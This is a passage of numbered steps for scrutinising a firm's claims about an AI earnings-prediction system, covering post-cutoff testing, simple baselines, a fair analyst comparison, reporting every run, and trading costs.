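2. Keep only the results that came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. That leaves 400 cases, in which the system scored 62% and the base rate was 58%. The system differs from the simple rule only when it predicts a decrease. It did so 100 times and was right in 58 of them, a net gain of 58 − 42 = 16 cases. With 100 coin flips, the standard deviation of that difference would be 10, so a gain of 16 could easily be luck.

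3. Compare the system with a strong simple model. Gradient-boosted trees trained on earlier accounts score 61.5% on the same 400 cases, only two cases fewer than Lantern. For a trading claim, the comparison should include simple trading rules. Besides always buying, the rules in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* included following the stock's 20-day momentum and following the returns of similar companies.

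4. Make the comparison with people fair. Lantern turned analysts' street forecasts into directions and scored them against GAAP earnings. When the system and the analysts both forecast street EPS on the same date, the analysts' median error is 0.4% of the share price and the system's is 0.6%.

5. Ask for every run. Lantern ran the system five times and advertised the best run. On the 400 later cases, the five scores were 62%, 61%, 60.5%, 60% and 59.5%. The average is 60.6%, which is below the score of the trees.

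6. Subtract costs. Lantern replaces half of its stocks on each side of the portfolio every month. For every dollar invested long and every dollar sold short, this means $24 of trades a year. At 0.15% per trade, trading costs 3.6% a year, and borrowing shares for the short side costs another 1%. The 6% return falls to 1.4%. If the portfolio's annual standard deviation is 8%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.175, and it would need about 125 years of results for an even chance of passing the usual test of significance.
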